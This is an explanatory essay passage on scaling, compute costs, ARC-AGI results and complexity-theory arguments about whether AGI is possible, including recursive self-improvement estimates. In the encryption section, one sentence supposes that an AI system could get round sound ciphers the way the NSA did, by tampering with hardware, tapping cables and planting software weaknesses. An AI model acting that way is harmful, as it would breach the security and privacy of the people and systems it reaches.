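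Sutton's essay also leaves room for better methods. He wants researchers to design methods by which a machine can discover things, and objects to building in what people have already discovered. Clause learning seems to meet this standard, because the solver derives its new clauses from the formula itself. A rule about rook endings does not, because it builds in what people already know about chess.

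Sutton's example of AlphaGo Zero supports his lesson well, since the program learned without human games and surpassed the version that had used them. His example of Deep Blue is a poor one because people supplied its rules for judging positions.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied six days later in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the most celebrated image-recognition networks of the time worked because people had built in the fact that an object may appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. The networks also lacked useful knowledge, such as the fact that stop signs are red, and one mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. People also chose the networks' structure and labelled their training images, so Brooks argued that the networks still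 depended on human ingenuity, only in different places. He wanted to count everything a solution requires, including that ingenuity and the electricity. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain.

Brooks's example about images has not held up well. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of pictures could match the best specialised networks if it trained on hundreds of millions of images. His point about where the ingenuity goes has held up better, but it conflicts with Sutton less than Brooks suggested, because Sutton never proposed doing without people who design learning methods. They disagree mainly about how much a designer should assume about the world.

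Brooks also doubted that hardware could keep producing gains, because progress in chips was slowing. That progress did slow, but companies bought many more chips.

Sutton has since argued that language models may conflict with his own lesson. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he granted that they use massive computation but said that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, the text of the internet. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why such a system could not start from a language model, and mentioned the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation than to learning how the physical world behaves. He also said that in every earlier case, people who started from human knowledge had become stuck with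 it.

This argument relies on a pattern, and the evidence since then is mixed. The models that settled open problems in 2026 learned first from human text and then by trial and error, the combination Patel defended. But mathematics is the easiest place for that combination to work, because a program can often check the result.

Sutton said in IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat* (2025) that more computing power helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they aim to build a system with a trillion adjustable weights that runs on 20 watts, and that Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he said at a conference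 in July 2026 that general intelligence might take another five, ten or 20 years.

Others emphasise computing power much more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes growth in computing as the key to AI progress, though it also considers new algorithms and data important. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks that an age of research has now returned, "just with big computers". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes him but finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

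### Chips, money and methods in language models

The extra computing power behind language models has come mostly from higher spending. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. Chips that double in power every two years improve only 1.4-fold a year. Growth in training computation has since slowed to about fivefold a year, which is still far more than better chips alone could supply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate about 90 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023.

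Training methods have improved quickly too. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. But they credited most of the improvement since GPT-2, between 60% and 95%, to increased computation.

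A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that the effects of hardware and methods are hard to separate here as well. It examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers tested the main innovations in small experiments and added gains reported in other papers, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest came from the change to transformers, whose advantage over the older type of network grows with the amount of computation. The transformer would therefore have improved efficiency much less at the amounts of computation used in 2012 than it did at those used in 2023.

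Such progress lowers prices for users. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell about five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributes about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. But the cost of running the newest models on such tests rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning.

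Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a great deal between tests. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year. The best open models that fit on a home graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

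Even a 13-fold gain every year would let exhaustive search handle fewer than four more true-or-false variables each year.

AI agents seem to be handling longer tasks for reasons beyond higher spending on each attempt. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, excluded models that cost too much relative to a person, and the length of task that the remaining models could complete still doubled about every three months, however strict the limit. The data may overstate the models' abilities, because the models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

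### Paying for a better answer

Since 2024 developers have trained language models by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They can therefore use more computation in training or on each problem, the same choice Jones studied in Hex. When OpenAI introduced the first such model, o1, in September 2024, it published graphs in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in either kind of computation.

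In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from the slopes of these lines that raising a score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computation at answering time, or about 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore helped only about as much as three times the computation at answering time, whereas in Hex it helped as much as 15 times the search.

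Companies could still make large increases because reinforcement learning had started as a tiny part of training computation. That share grew quickly, and in July 2025 a graph from xAI showed its Grok 4 model using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for all earlier training. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training computation by about 5.5. Ord's estimate depends on a few published graphs, mostly from one company, and models have improved so much since then that the exchange rate has probably changed with the methods.

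### ARC-AGI and the enumeration of programs

The ARC-AGI tests show what exhaustive search, learned models and extra computing can each achieve on the same puzzles. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from a few examples. Each task shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the left grid into the right one in every pair. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

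Enumerating programs was the best method at first. Johan Sonder Wind, who won a 2020 Kaggle competition, wrote 142 simple operations on grids, such as cropping, mirroring and recolouring. His program tried combinations of up to about four operations and kept those that reproduced all the examples. It solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks. There are about 400 million sequences of four operations, few enough for an ordinary computer to try a large share of them. At one step per sequence, the machine in the growth table could try every sequence of 11 operations within a year, but would need about six million years for sequences of 15.

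Chollet and his collaborators later found that 49% of the hidden tasks had each been solved by at least one program in the 2020 competition. Nearly all of these programs used some form of enumeration, so about half of the test gave little evidence about general intelligence.

Language models greatly narrowed the search. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short Python programs for each task and kept the ones that fit the examples. This method solved about half of a public set of tasks. Such programs typically have hundreds of characters, so 8,000 is a tiny fraction of the number an exhaustive search would have to try.

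That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a hidden set of tasks from the benchmark's first version. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%, a gain of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase. At the higher setting, each task cost an estimated $4,500.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. Its designers left out every task that a program in the 2020 competition had solved. The new tasks combine several rules, or make a rule depend on the surrounding pattern, so the shortest program that solves one is longer. Wind's program scored 1.6%. The public version of OpenAI's o3 scored only about 3%, so the tasks were also hard for methods other than enumeration. People who took the test averaged about 60%. The organisers began to publish the cost of each task beside the score, so that a system could no longer appear intelligent just because more money was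 spent on running it.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI o3, high-computation preview | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |

The cost of a score near 90% on the first version fell almost 390-fold in a year, far more than faster chips could explain. On the second version, the score rose by 30 points in two months while the cost per task fell slightly.

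ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal by acting. Each level's score is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the system takes, squared, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%. Trying every action in turn therefore earns almost nothing, even when it eventually wins. People could complete all the games, but the leading language models scored below 1% at launch, several months before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

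## Arguments that complexity theory rules out artificial general intelligence

Several writers have argued that complexity theory puts general intelligence, or anything far beyond the human level, out of reach. This is a much stronger claim than low scores on a test such as ARC-AGI-3 support, since those scores show only what particular systems could not do when they took it. The arguments mostly start from true theorems, but their weak step is usually applying a theorem about one problem to the problem of building an intelligent machine.

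### The Ingenia Theorem

The most ambitious argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it. But they claim to have proved that nobody can build such a machine by training it on examples of human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any training method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia's task is called AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. Ingenia can draw as many samples as there is time for from D, a distribution of situations and behaviours, and has to find a program A of at most K bits for which

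Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the score random choice would achieve. The margin ε(n) only has to be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. Suppose people might show 16 of 1,024 possible behaviours. Random choice is then right about 1.6% of the time, and with n = 1,000 and d = 1, a program that is right 1.7% of the time passes. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made the requirement this weak, reasoning that if such a crude imitation is out of reach, a good one must be too.

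The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a size limit k and a source of samples (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one. The problem is to decide whether some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. This problem is NP-hard, a result van Rooij and colleagues take from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

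Suppose that some training method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. An algorithm could give this method the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, so that random choice scores 50%. It could run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, the best program should score at least 51% if a perfect predictor exists. If none exists, in one version of the problem no program can score above 50.1%. A test on 100,000 fresh samples can tell these scores apart. The training method would thus give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and almost nobody thinks such an algorithm exists.

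Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, and that people who find it human-like have not tested it critically enough. They also argue that building the parts of a mind separately would not help, because assembling them would then have to be intractable.

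### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified a gap in the reduction. He points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution that an efficient program can generate. A training method that works on human behaviour might fail completely on the artificial samples of Perfect-vs-Chance, and so would not solve that problem. The proof needs a method that can learn every such distribution, so it rules out only a universal learner. Computer scientists have assumed since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that no fast universal learner exists.

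Guerzhoy shows how large the gap is by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof does not depend on D being about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, and "prove" that no program can learn to label them, although programs have done so since 2012. The same proof would apply to deciding whether an image is brighter than average grey, which is trivial to learn. The fact that some distributions are hard to learn does not imply that human behaviour is, just as the NP-completeness of SAT does not imply that a particular formula is hard to solve.

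A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", since nobody can reduce a problem to one that has no exact definition. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, learned quickly because their structure suited photographs. Perhaps nobody will ever find a bias that suits general intelligence, but no theorem rules out such a bias.

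One possible repair to the argument uses the fact that people can follow algorithms, some of which produce output that no learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include the steps they wrote down, learning may become easy. If the data leave those steps out, the problem becomes artificial, like expecting a learner to predict messages that people encrypted with a secret key missing from the data.

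Van Rooij and colleagues also present their theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Ingenia's data, unlike real data, are perfect. Perfect data make the task easier, but requiring the method to work on every distribution makes it harder, so the theorem does not give a bound on the real task. Unlike the proof about 610-symbol statements in WS1S, NP-hardness also does not indicate the size at which a problem becomes infeasible.

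The objection defeats the claim of a proof but leaves open whether learning human behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. The reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest still treat the theorem as established, do not cite Guerzhoy, and say they expect the sun to burn out before machine learning produces AGI.

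### Training a network with three units

A much older theorem seems to show that even tiny neural networks cannot be trained. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest of MIT studied a network of three units, each of which outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether some choice of weights makes the network label a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete.

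A seating problem illustrates the main idea of the proof. A host must seat guests at two tables so that certain groups of three are not all at the same table. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. In the corresponding training data, each example is a list of guests. The network must output "yes" for the empty list, "no" for every list of one guest, and "yes" for each of the groups of three. Two of the units take the list as input, and the third outputs "yes" only if both of them do.

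Each of the two units gives every guest a weight. Its threshold must be below zero because it has to accept the empty list, whose total is zero. At least one unit must reject each single guest, and that unit determines the guest's table. If one unit rejected all three members of a group individually, each would have a weight below the threshold. Their total would be lower still, so the unit would also reject the group, which the examples forbid. Weights that fit the data therefore give a valid seating. Conversely, given a valid seating, the data can be fitted by having each unit assign −1 to the guests at its own table and 3 to the others, with a threshold of −0.5. The full proof adds a few examples that force the third unit to behave as described.

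Engineers nonetheless train networks with billions of weights every day. This is possible partly because the theorem concerns the worst possible data. Photographs and sentences do not encode seating puzzles, so a method that fails on such puzzles may still work well on photographs.

Another reason is that the theorem fixes the size of the network. Blum and Rivest described a network that is hard to train but can be replaced with a more powerful one that is easy to train. Suppose the third unit answers "yes" when the other two agree. Each of those two answers according to the sign of a weighted total of its inputs, so they agree when the product of the two totals is positive. That product is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. A single unit that receives all those products can do the same job, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 inputs, it needs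 about 5,000 products. In 2018 and 2019 several research groups proved that the usual training method can fit almost any set of examples if the network is wide enough, though their proofs required networks far wider than those in use.

Allowing some errors helps less than it might seem. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2006 that even when a single unit could label 99% of the examples correctly, finding one that labels 51% correctly is NP-hard. Larger networks are also hard to train in some worst cases. Predicting new examples is harder than fitting known ones, and Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that if standard encryption is secure, no efficient method can learn some simple rules, whatever kind of network or program it uses. Whether training succeeds depends on the real-world data available.

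### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert proved a theorem of this kind for learning in 1996, and with William Macready one for search in 1997. The search version compares two methods, a₁ and a₂, that look for a candidate with a high score and never test the same candidate twice:

Σ(f) P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ(f) P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a rule that scores every candidate, d is the list of scores a method has seen after m tests, and the sum covers every possible rule. Whatever one method gains over another on some rules, it loses on the rest. Some people conclude that a general problem-solver is impossible, because no method can beat random guessing when averaged over all problems.

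The learning version can be checked on a small case. Suppose a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the eight strings of three bits. A learner has seen seven of the answers, and in all seven the answer was "yes" exactly when the first bit was 1. Two of the 256 possible rules fit these answers, one that continues the pattern on the eighth string and one that breaks it. If all 256 rules are equally likely, the eighth answer is as likely to break the pattern as to follow it.

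The argument depends on the assumption that all rules are equally likely, which is very unrealistic. For strings of 20 bits there are 2^1,048,576 rules. Fewer than 2^1,000 programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most that many rules can have one. Almost every rule in the average is therefore a random table of answers, in which nothing learned about one string applies to any other. Failing on those tables doesn't matter for an intelligent system, since nobody needs to solve them.

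These theorems apply to people as well as machines. Averaged over all possible rules, a doctor who has studied thousands of patients diagnoses the next one no better than a coin toss. Doctors do better in practice because illnesses have regular causes. Guerzhoy, following the philosopher David Hume, calls the success of this kind of learning a contingent fact about the universe. The theorems do show that every successful learner makes some assumption about the world. Solomonoff's preference for short programs is one such assumption, and it is compatible with a very wide range of abilities.

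### Steep complexity and runaway gains

Other arguments allow that human-level AI is possible but deny that it could improve itself far beyond that level. In 2014 the writer Ramez Naam argued that designing minds probably gets much harder as the minds get better, just as modelling molecules gets much harder as they grow. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, sets out the reasoning behind such claims. The reasoning is that most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. The slightly greater rewards this brings would make little difference in the long run, so AI would have only small effects.

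Gwern disputes every step of the argument, though some replies are better than others. One is that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed or code quality. This is a strong objection for tasks that take polynomial time but a weak one for exhaustive search, which gains little from faster hardware.

A stronger reply is that approximate answers are often good enough. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Closing the remaining gap would be worth little to a shipping company. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour this close to the shortest on every instance of the travelling salesman problem, but that does not prevent results like this on actual maps.

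Gwern also notes that people can often change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that steers badly can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. This reply is also sound, because a lower bound for one problem does not apply to an easier problem that serves the same purpose.

Small advantages can also bring large rewards, especially in competition. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 rating of a leading chess program in 2016. The difference implies that the program would score about 94% against Carlsen. If we treat that score as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. By the historical trend that Thompson and colleagues measured, a gap this large corresponds to roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power. That increase lets a program look only a few moves further ahead, but this is enough to win nearly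 every match. Such returns are not universal, as the slow improvement of weather forecasts shows.

In the argument about self-improvement, Naam supposed that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Doubling the designer's ability multiplies the intelligence it can design by √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Naam also overlooks that the human team, with an intelligence of 1, had already built an AI with an intelligence of 2. At that rate, a designer with an intelligence of 2 should reach 2 × √2, or about 2.8.

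The table continues this calculation on three assumptions. Every generation works for the same length of time.

| Designer's product | Same hardware, each generation starts from scratch | Same hardware, each generation keeps earlier work | Hardware doubles each generation, each starts from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
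| Fourth AI | 3.7 | 6.8 | 16 |
| Long run | never exceeds 4 | rises by about 2 each time | doubles each time |

The second column shows the gains levelling off, as Naam expected. They don't level off if each generation builds on the work of the last, as engineers do, or gets more computers. Even where the gains level off, the final AI is four times as intelligent as the people who started the process. Gwern thinks this matters most, because improvement need not continue forever to leave people far behind.

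Nobody has measured the exponent that the table assumes, and intelligence probably cannot be measured on such a scale. Complexity theory cannot determine the exponent, because "design a better mind" is not a problem with defined instances and correct answers. Naam's argument gives a reason to doubt a sudden leap on fixed hardware, but how fast AI could improve as hardware grows has to be measured.

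### The step count of a language model

In 2025 Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, applied complexity theory directly to language models in "Hallucination Stations". A model performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for a prompt of a given length, however hard the question is. For a prompt of N tokens, it performs on the order of N^2 × d operations, where d is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. One small model with about three billion weights performs some 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt. Sikka and Sikka argue that a model cannot carry out a task that takes more steps than the model performs, so its answer will be unreliable. They add that one model cannot check another's work when checking also takes too many steps.

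Their count overstates how many steps some tasks need relative to the length of the prompt. One of their examples is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, which takes about n^3 steps by the schoolbook method. But a prompt that contains both tables has at least 2n^2 tokens. For 100-by-100 tables, the prompt's length N is at least 20,000 tokens, so the N^2 term in the model's operation count is at least 400 million, while the multiplication takes about a million steps. A model may well get the product wrong, but not because it performs too few operations.

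A transformer's immediate answers are limited mainly by its fixed number of layers, which prevents it from carrying out a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Writing out intermediate results removes this limit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers that write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens before answering can solve all the problems in P and no others.

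Sikka and Sikka anticipated this reply and answered that models have far too few tokens for many tasks. This was a reasonable point about the products on sale in 2025, but the limit depends on spending. A year later, OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Tools weaken the argument further. A model can write a program of a few lines that multiplies two tables of numbers, then run it so that an ordinary processor does the calculation. The same approach worked for the Towers of Hanoi. Checking doesn't have to depend on a second language model either, since the proof assistant Lean can check a proof of any length that fits in a computer.

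The rest of the claim is true but modest. A language model that has to answer at once, without tools, cannot do long calculations, and neither can a person who has to answer in one second. Some tasks that Sikka and Sikka mention, such as confirming that a tour is the shortest possible, are hard for every known method in the worst case.

### People under the same limits

If an intractability result applied to every physical system, it would apply to brains. Scott Aaronson makes this point in a passage that Gwern quotes, writing that P ≠ NP would limit "all classical digital computation" and so, plausibly, human brains as well. To defeat people, he writes, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than people have, not a fast way to solve NP-complete problems.

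The philosopher Jerry Fodor used complexity to cast doubt on computational accounts of the mind. Anyone who acts has to work out which of their beliefs the action changes. This task, known as the frame problem, is intractable in general. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, observes that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. People regularly overlook consequences, and a machine that did so no more often than they do would meet the human standard.

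Guerzhoy also cites the existence of people as evidence against intractability claims. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP or people are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more sensible.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that learning from samples of human behaviour is intractable. The evolution of human intelligence counts against the broader claim that no process could produce it, but not against this one, because evolution had no such samples to learn from. Children are a better counterexample. They learn to behave like the people around them from far less data than any language model uses, partly because evolution gave them suitable inductive biases. If such biases can make human behaviour learnable for a child,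 the learning problem is not hard for every learner, and the remaining difficulty is finding such biases for a machine.

### Encryption and Optiland

Keith Adams, an investor who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, proposes in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that the hardness of problems is a firmer basis than intelligence for deciding what AI can and cannot do. Encryption is the best case for this view. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys. The machine in the growth table, testing 10^18 keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and about 4 × 10^51 years to try all 256-bit keys. If no attack on a cipher is much faster than trying every key, greater intelligence does not help to break it.

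Nobody has proved that any such cipher is secure. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would show only that some instances of a problem are hard, while a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. The exception is the one-time pad, which has been proved secure. It uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, so an attacker who tries every key finds every possible message of that length and cannot tell which is real.

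Attackers can also get around a sound cipher without breaking it. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency obtained secrets by intercepting computers in the post to add hardware, tapping cables between data centres and hiding weaknesses in widely used software. An AI system could try the same methods.

If P equalled NP in a practical way, computers could quickly find anything they can quickly check, including good schedules, short proofs and other people's cryptographic keys. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the present situation, which Fortnow calls Optiland, as one where AI and other advances bring most of these benefits while codes remain unbroken. This is possible because delivery routes, chip designs and theorems contain patterns that a solver or a trained network can exploit, while cryptographers choose keys at random and design ciphers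 to leave no such patterns.
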